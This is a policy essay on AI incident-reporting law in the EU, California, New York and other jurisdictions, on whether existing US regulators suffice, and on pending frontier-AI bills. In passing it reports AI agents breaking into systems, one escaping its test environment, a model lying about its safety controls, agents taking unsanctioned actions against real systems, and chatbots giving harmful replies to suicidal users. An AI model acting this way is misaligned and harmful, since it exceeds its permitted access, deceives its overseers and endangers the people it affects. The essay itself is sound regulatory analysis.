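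New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along Californian lines. It will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and the reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader in one respect. Its reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which is close to a definition of agentic harm, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act uses California's four categories instead.

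### Five events

The table below applies these definitions to a robotaxi that breaks a pedestrian's leg, a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, a hiring tool that passes 10 percent of men and 9 percent of equally qualified women, a false answer that millions believe, and an agent that breaks into a company's computers without physically hurting anyone. It assumes all the rules described above are in force.

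| Event | EU, high-risk systems | EU, largest models: the Act | EU, largest models: the code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi injury | No | No | No | No |
| Suicide | No | Yes | Yes, within 10 days | No |
| Hiring gap | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| False answer | No | No | No | No |
| Agent's break-in | Usually no | Unclear | Yes, within 5 days | Only if the model deceived its developer |

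The broken leg in the robotaxi case is "serious harm to a person's health", so it fits the EU definition of a serious incident. But the AI Act leaves cars to vehicle law. Only a handful of its articles apply to motor vehicles and several other products, and Article 73, the reporting requirement, is not one of them. The Act's rules for the largest models would matter only if such a model were driving the car. Similarly, in California, a robotaxi company that had not trained a frontier model would have no duty under SB 53. At the US federal level, NHTSA's standing order already requires a report of this injury within five days.

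In the suicide case, the general chatbot is not a high-risk system, because its maker doesn't intend it for any of the listed uses. If it runs on one of the largest models, however, Article 55 applies. The phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad enough to cover months of replies that deepened somebody's despair. The company could argue that a chatbot that answered as designed did not malfunction, but this would probably fail because the definition also covers any "incident". A more practical obstacle is that the company may not learn of the death, even if it flagged hundreds of the user's messages. The maker of a companion app that runs on a smaller model has no duty to report.

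One death is far below California's threshold of more than 50 people, and a chatbot being too agreeable does not count as a loss of control. Even 60 suicides in a year would not count as a catastrophic risk if they followed 60 separate conversations, because the deaths must arise from a single incident.

Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so whether a company must report a one-point hiring gap depends on whether the gap infringes EU equality law, which forbids disparate impact unless the employer can justify it. In a 1999 case about British employment rights, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met a qualifying condition. The EU's Court of Justice thought that this gap did not look large enough by itself to show disparate impact, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. A tool that favoured men by one point every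 year might therefore infringe the law.

The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 supports a fairly broad reading. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a reportable incident. But the time limit for reporting starts only when somebody becomes aware of the incident, and nobody can detect a one-point gap without comparing thousands of applicants. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to employers that use such systems, but did not require them to look. In California and New York, a hiring gap falls outside every reporting category because it causes no death or injury.

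The EU's code tells its signatories to assess "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, but the EU's list of incidents that companies must report doesn't include people coming to believe something false. If a false answer about medicine made a reader seriously ill, the company might have to report the illness. SB 53 has the same gap. CalMatters reports that critics say the law's definition of catastrophic risk ignores disinformation and the potential to perpetuate sexism or racism.

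An AI agent that breaks into a company's systems will usually fall outside Article 73 of the EU AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. If the agent runs on one of the largest models, the developer's duty to report under the Act depends on whether the intrusion seriously harmed property, or exposed personal data in a way that infringed fundamental rights. Copying a few files might do neither. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, as a separate reason to report. Only companies that signed the code are committed to it, so Meta, which did not sign, could follow the Act's narrower definition.

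California's SB 53 covers cyberattacks by an unsupervised model only where they could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is physically injured. The remaining category is deception, and Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* gives the example of a model that lies about how well its safety controls are working. An agent that escapes its test environment through a hole it found has evaded control but may not have deceived anyone. If nobody was hurt, its developer could reasonably conclude that SB 53 required no report.

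### Whether the definition or the scope is at fault

In *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (April 2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues wrote that the EU definition "excludes many harms that any common-sense reading would consider serious". Likely examples are a false answer and a widower's dependence on a companion bot, if it makes him lonely but not ill.

Mengesha and colleagues are right that the robotaxi injury and the suicide escape Article 73, but they miss part of the cause. Both incidents fit the definition, but neither a car nor a general chatbot falls within the article's scope, so a longer list of harms would not make either incident reportable. Mengesha and colleagues also object that EU reports go to different bodies with no duty to combine them. This is too strong, since national authorities must notify the Commission, which also runs the AI Office. Mengesha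 and colleagues are right, however, that nobody has to publish the reports.

The paper describes the laws in California and New York as narrower still, and states that no other jurisdiction requires or encourages reports of AI incidents. California's law does more than the paper describes. It also lets members of the public report incidents, encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models, and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

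Mengesha and colleagues' claim about the rest of the world is wrong as it stands. Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government since August 2023. That duty mainly serves censorship, so Mengesha and colleagues might fairly leave it out. It is harder to justify leaving out NHTSA's order on automated driving, which covers only AI systems, or a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report harmful events involving generative AI.

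The Brazilian rule appears in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026), which surveys the EU and 19 countries, including Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. These countries have no developer of the most advanced models but matter as markets or rule-makers. The survey excludes the United States and China. The researchers looked for a complete reporting duty, which they say needs four parts: somebody to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report.

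Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though EU law still binds companies in two of them, France and Germany. The other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Across the whole sample, the researchers found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting, and 19 of them state no consequence for failing to report. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the AI Act, and the third is the rule for Brazilian courts.

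The survey found no binding rule in force outside the EU that requires providers to report serious AI incidents. South Korea has a general AI law with binding obligations on developers, but the law creates no channel for incident reports. The only Korean reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, under which a bank should report immediately if an AI incident might become a systemic risk. India relies partly on its cybersecurity agency, whose six-hour reporting rule now lists attacks that exploit AI. Using an existing channel is quick and inexpensive, but it covers only AI incidents that resemble the events it was built for. An AI failure that leaks no data and interrupts no service may not have to be reported.

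The survey counts Europe's Article 73 as binding and in force. This is formally correct but overstates Europe's current reporting requirements, because no company is likely to owe a report under it before December 2027. The survey also found that no jurisdiction in the sample requires companies to report near misses. None has a body responsible for comparing reports from different companies either, so if five developers each reported a similar incident, nobody would have the task of noticing the similarity.

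### Incidents that reach the news

The main public record of AI incidents comes from databases that companies have no duty to contribute to. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Volunteers submit reports to the first, and human editors check them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, builds the second by using language models to sort news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

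These databases cover a wider range of incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI, so it could include the robotaxi injury, the suicide and the break-in, and the hiring gap if somebody sued over it. It has no 50-casualty threshold and no list of high-risk uses. It is also public, so regulators, journalists and rival companies can look for patterns in it.

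Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps an event must pass through to appear in an incident database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and pass it to a person who will publish it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If an event had a 70 percent chance of passing each step, it would have about a 12 percent chance of passing all six. Dramatic injuries to English-speaking people are the most likely to be included. A credit model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with few reporters may never appear in the database.

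Companies must report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, so the official count can be compared with news coverage. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports, for injuries and property damage involving highly automated vehicles in the United States. They found four matching entries for 2024 and four for 2025. Over the same period, incidents reported to NHTSA rose by 85 percent, from 526 to 975. The researchers estimated that the distance driven doubled, from 78 million to 156 million miles, so incidents per mile fell slightly.

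The OECD system can also overcount incidents. It groups articles only if they appear within four days of one another, so a death, a lawsuit months later and the trial after that may become three entries. It also includes general stories about trends. In one search for chatbots and self-harm in the United States, the researchers found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

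To learn whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous, researchers applied OpenAI's published percentages to other chatbots as well. They estimated that chatbots gave bad replies in 2.4 million of about 4 million conversations about suicide in 2024, and in 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. By these estimates, more people received harmful replies, but the share of conversations with bad replies fell from 60 percent to a third. Another calculation in the same study, based on the OECD entries and the number of people using chatbots for emotional support, suggested that the risk per user was rising. The result evidently depends on what researchers count, and neither database records how many people use a product.

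Wei and Heim add that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and that its entries often lack the information engineers would need to prevent a repeat. Aviation has a more mature reporting system. One study they cite estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration received reports of 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports came through one central channel, but air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of them and added detail to another 7 percent.

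A news-based database cannot record events that journalists have not heard of, such as the false murder tip before Anthropic disclosed it. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, reported 19 cases across ten test runs in which agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues found no binding British rule that would have required a developer to report such cases, so the public knows the number because the institute chose to publish it.

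## Whether existing regulators are enough

Weak reporting laws alone do not show that the United States needs a new AI regulator. Agencies already oversee cars, medical devices, banks and advertising, and many people would leave AI in those fields to them. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) told the White House in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* that existing statutes on fraud, discrimination and product safety already deal with most AI harms. Their centre discloses that its funders include companies on both sides of the issue. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also takes reliance on existing law as the default, and Lina Khan and Andrew Ferguson have both supported using existing law against AI companies at the FTC.

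Put in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. Serious AI harm happens in a field that some agency regulates.
2. That agency can force companies to produce evidence.
3. The agency hears about the harm.
4. The agency's statute covers that kind of harm.

If all four premises are true of the same harm, an existing regulator can see it, and a new one would mostly duplicate its work. If each premise were true of 80 percent of serious AI harms, all four would be true of at most 80 percent, if the exceptions were always the same cases, and of only 20 percent if the exceptions never overlapped.

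### Testing the premises

Existing regulators leave a gap because no agency oversees the AI model itself. In *Are Existing American Regulators and Laws Enough to Govern AI*, Czyz imagines companies using one language model to write undisclosed advertising, screen out job applicants and mislead people about their debts. The FTC, the EEOC and the CFPB would each pursue one of these practices after the harm had occurred, but nobody would be responsible for the model used in all three.

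Defenders of existing regulators can reply that the harm models do to people usually comes from how someone uses them. An employer who unlawfully rejects applicants must answer to the EEOC whatever software it used, and the EEOC knows employment law better than a new AI agency would. Czyz recognises this trade-off and suggests a single body with representatives from each major regulator.

British regulators took a similar view before a parliamentary committee in February 2026, Computer Weekly reports. The Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti had pointed out that medicines have their own regulator, but the witnesses preferred a body to coordinate the 13 or more UK regulators with some responsibility for AI, because a technology with so many uses needs people who know each field.

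This answer does not cover harm that occurs before a product has customers. OpenAI was still testing its prototype when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The British witnesses said their powers apply only to particular uses of AI, once somebody has deployed it. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot approve or refuse a new AI product in advance.

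Premise 2 is the safest of the four. NHTSA, the FDA, the FTC and the bank supervisors can all force companies to hand over records. One exception is that the NCUA has no power over credit unions' software suppliers, but Congress could fix that with a short amendment. A deeper problem is that an agency has to know roughly what to ask for, as the FTC must when it sends demands to AI developers. Bank examiners avoid this problem by visiting on a schedule. No federal statute gives an agency the same routine access to AI developers.

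Premise 3 fails most often. Rejected job applicants do not know that a tool marked them down, Australian officials learned of the Medicare intrusion 84 days late, and no federal agency gets regular reports about people who become ill while using a chatbot. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that existing law may in many cases give agencies the tools they need, but that agencies need better information about where risks arise.

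Agencies could improve that information without waiting for Congress. NHTSA had no AI statute when it ordered companies to report crashes in 2021. The FTC could do something similar, because Section 6(b) lets it require annual reports as well as answers to one-off questions. It can question up to nine companies without White House clearance, which is enough to cover most of the American developers of the largest models. But the FTC has not ordered such reports, and a later commission could cancel them. Premise 3 is therefore not yet true for chatbots and agents, though it could become true.

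Premise 4 is false for several of the harms in earlier sections. The FTC does not ordinarily count distress as an injury, and no agency has authority over false beliefs as such or over jobs lost to software. But some of these exclusions are deliberate. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the British committee that Parliament had "explicitly decided" to keep legal but harmful content out of its online-safety law, except where it harms children. A legislature may reasonably prefer tolerating some misinformation to letting officials judge what people should believe.

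That defence is much weaker for delusion and dependence. When the FTC discounted emotional harm in 1980, neither it nor Congress had considered software that talks to a lonely person every night for months.

### The inventory that agencies did not make

In 2019 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their authority over AI. In 2020 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the White House, told each agency to list the statutes under which it could regulate AI and the AI-related information it collected from companies. The lists would have directly tested premises 2 and 3.

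Researchers at Stanford University found that about 88 percent of the agencies the order probably covered had not submitted a plan by late 2022. Only the Department of Health and Human Services answered in detail, according to a 2024 report by two policy groups, Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress. This does not show that the other agencies lacked power, because a new president took office two months after the instructions went out, and some agencies may have assumed nobody would check.

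Agencies did better with a later duty to publish plans for managing their own use of AI. Fifty-five published a plan or a formal statement, and 19 of the 24 largest met the deadline, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. But that duty did not cover their powers over companies. The government has since rescinded the order and memo behind it, as Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* notes.

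The 2024 report, which was meant to fill part of the gap, makes more than 80 recommendations for using existing powers, covering the White House and the labour, education, housing and financial regulators. It leaves out the FTC, which the two groups thought was already ahead. The recommendations suggest that agencies have a good deal of unused authority, but the groups did not assess how each recommendation would fare in court.

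Courts have since become a bigger obstacle. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that stretches an old law to cover AI must now persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. The Center for American Progress itself thinks new legislation will be needed.

### Money and willingness

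Even if all four premises held, an agency would still have to attribute harms, which takes data and expert staff. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the parliamentary committee that the government should begin by funding existing regulators properly and paying for them to work together. Restoring the commission's frozen budget to its 2012 value would take about £26 million a year, £9 million more than it gets now. That is a small sum for a government that wants to avoid setting up a new regulator.

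But the committee also heard calls for compulsory audits and for legal gateways that would let regulators share information. A larger budget would not give regulators these powers.

Money is scarce on the American side too. Gailmard and colleagues note that the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had $10 million for 2024. Amazon's investment in Anthropic was 400 times as large. An agency with so little money cannot easily hire people who understand the systems it is supposed to judge.

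More money would mainly restore regulators' ability to attribute harms, and it would pay for some of the searches that could reveal a hiring gap. It would do little where an agency has deliberately stopped looking. The EEOC closed its disparate-impact charges and the CFPB dropped statistical tests for lending bias because their leaders objected to the legal theory, not because they lacked funds.

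### Old rules that get in the way

Fruits and colleagues argue the opposite, that some existing rules are too strict for AI because their drafters assumed a human operator. The Federal Aviation Administration requires pilots to hold medical certificates, which makes no sense for software. NHTSA's brake standard requires a foot control. In January 2018, General Motors requested an exemption for a self-driving car. NHTSA took 15 months to invite public comment and had not decided when the company withdrew its request in 2020.

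They want agencies to grant waivers, watch what happens and write rules later. Their model is a 2004 law on private spaceflight. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to license launches and investigate accidents, but Congress barred it from issuing most rules to protect the people on board until there had been enough flights to learn from.

This is a good argument for waiting only where a regulator tracks what happens. The aviation agency licenses space launches, so it knows how many there have been and which went wrong. No equivalent agency oversees chatbots or hiring tools, and without that information a regulator will learn little by waiting. The pause can also last longer than planned. Congress first set the ban on spaceflight passenger safety rules to end in 2012 and has repeatedly extended it.

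Old rules can restrict companies without helping regulators learn about harm. A standard for foot brakes, for example, limits what a company may build but does not affect whether NHTSA hears about a crash.

### What each remedy would repair

Each of the main proposals for reform would repair some of the five conditions and leave others as they are:

| Remedy | What it would repair | What it would leave |
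|---|---|---|
| Adverse-event reporting | Signal, for harm that somebody notices | Recognised harm and most of attribution |
| A shared reporting hub | Signal, including near misses and harm that falls between agencies | Compulsory power |
| An investigative board | Attribution, and compulsory power if it can issue subpoenas | Signal and recognised harm |
| A wider definition of injury | Recognised harm | Signal and attribution |
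| A regulator for the largest models | Remit, signal and compulsory power over their developers | All harm from smaller models |

*Adverse-event reporting* is an ongoing system for companies, professionals or the public to report harm to a government body, as with the FDA's device reports. Gailmard and colleagues would require companies to report a short list of severe events and let anybody report lesser ones voluntarily.

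They recommend this split because a broad or vague duty could bury the agency in useless reports. If chatbot companies had to report every user who showed signs of suicidal planning, ChatGPT alone would produce 1.2 million reports a week worldwide, based on OpenAI's 2025 figures. An agency would need 2,500 full-time staff just to read them at five minutes each. A duty to report only known deaths and hospital admissions would be manageable.

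*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends adding reports from the public and using one standard format for all reports, but these changes would not reveal a one-point hiring gap.

A *shared reporting hub* would collect AI incidents from every field in one place. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary, confidential hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which cannot punish anyone. Companies, researchers and whistleblowers could all report incidents and near misses to it. If five developers had similar failures, the hub's staff could notice. The paper estimates that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Compulsory reporting would probably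 cost more. The paper puts the 2024 funding for a federal program on compulsory cyber-incident reports at $73.9 million.

A company may not volunteer an incident that embarrasses it. Croxton and colleagues would reward companies that report by giving them earlier or fuller access to the hub's data, and they expect enforcement agencies to look more favourably on those companies. But they would also let the hub's staff pass incidents to the FTC and the Justice Department, while trying to limit retribution against companies that came forward. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries are used both to learn from incidents and to punish, because fear of a fine deters candid reports. The practical answer may be to have several reporting channels. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers, alongside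 its compulsory rules.

CSET recommends creating an investigative board like the NTSB to find out why serious AI incidents happen. The NTSB costs roughly $140 million a year, though a board for AI could start much smaller. The AI board would depend on others to report incidents, could only recommend changes, and would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

Investigators of AI incidents have one advantage over those who study air crashes. If the developer has kept the model and the logs, the board can run the same agent through the same situation thousands of times and see how often it goes wrong. The law would have to require companies to keep both. The method would help much less with psychological harm, since nobody can rerun five months of a man's life without the chatbot to see whether he would still have been harmed.

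Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes combining investigation with notice and enforcement. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a *national security case*, a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of harms such as a major cyberattack. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency could then examine the model and order developers to improve their safeguards.

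Ortega's plan would fix signal, compulsory power and attribution together, but only for threats to national security. It applies only to models that the public can use, so it would not cover the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Ortega thinks Congress could extend the plan to internal models. The agency would judge incidents against claims that developers write themselves. A cautious lawyer would make as few claims as possible, much as the maker of a wellness app avoids medical claims, so the agency would need the power to reject a case that claims too little.

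Enacting a wider definition of injury would cost the government almost nothing. Congress could state that serious psychological injury counts as substantial injury under the FTC Act. It could also write disparate impact into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, ending the dispute over whether the Act ever covered it.

The objection is that broad wording invites overreach, as the FTC found after the 1970s. Fruits and colleagues warn that early rules for a new technology tend to be both too broad and too narrow. A rule that covered any distress would apply to a chatbot that told someone an unwelcome truth, while a rule that required a diagnosis would miss a widower who sleeps badly and no longer sees his friends. Congress could set a standard between the two by requiring a lasting loss of the ability to work, study or look after oneself. The FTC would still have to show that the chatbot caused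 the loss.

### A regulator for the largest models

Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department for the most advanced AI. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's law (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

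Under the July version of the bill, developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new under secretary for AI security. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four types of incident require no harm. Three of the four types in California's law do require harm. The bill would also create a public register of large developers. Transformer reports that Trahan has since revised the bill, which still sets no binding federal safety standards.

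Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is only an outline from three House members, one of them a Republican. The outline includes mandatory incident reporting, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

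According to Transformer, the SAFE AI proposal would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as bank supervisors work inside the largest banks. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help with break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, because the hacking law requires intent and nobody intended that break-in.

The main cost would be expert staff. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, Fatima Khan (2026) argues that a power to hold back releases constrains companies only as much as the agency's capacity allows. If NHTSA's 15 months on the General Motors petition are any guide, a slow agency could still be at an early stage when the company replaces the model. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

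If the government cannot do the assessments itself, it has to rely on private assessors, and companies may gain influence over them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage bonds they rated, and gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would give licensed assessors broad immunity from lawsuits, except over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would exempt their reports from freedom-of-information requests. Those provisions would encourage assessors to take the work and companies to be open with them, but they would also remove two ways for outsiders to catch an assessor who was too lenient with a client.

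The bill's safeguard is a yearly GAO report on whether the assessors remain independent. Having the government assign assessors to companies would be a stronger safeguard. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen called for mandatory independent audits, with standards set by the government rather than the companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry fears that audits under an earlier draft of the bill could expose trade secrets.

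Gailmard and colleagues describe another form of capture, in which established companies lobby for regulation because it protects them from competitors. A large developer can afford audits and 72-hour reports more easily than a new one. The 10²⁶ threshold keeps most small companies out of the FRONTIER Act, but it also exempts dangerous models trained with less computing power.

The proposals have also divided people over state law. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework should replace the states' rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Fruits and colleagues cite an estimate that differing state privacy laws could cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would have overridden state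 AI laws.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft that preceded FRONTIER the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. After the sponsors narrowed the override, Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to Capitol Releases. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, Transformer reports. California already receives incident reports from developers, and a federal override could end them before a new federal office was ready to take over, making harm harder for regulators to see.

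None of the three is law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even if one of them passes, the same agencies will still oversee a bank's scoring model, a hiring tool or a companion bot that runs on a small model.
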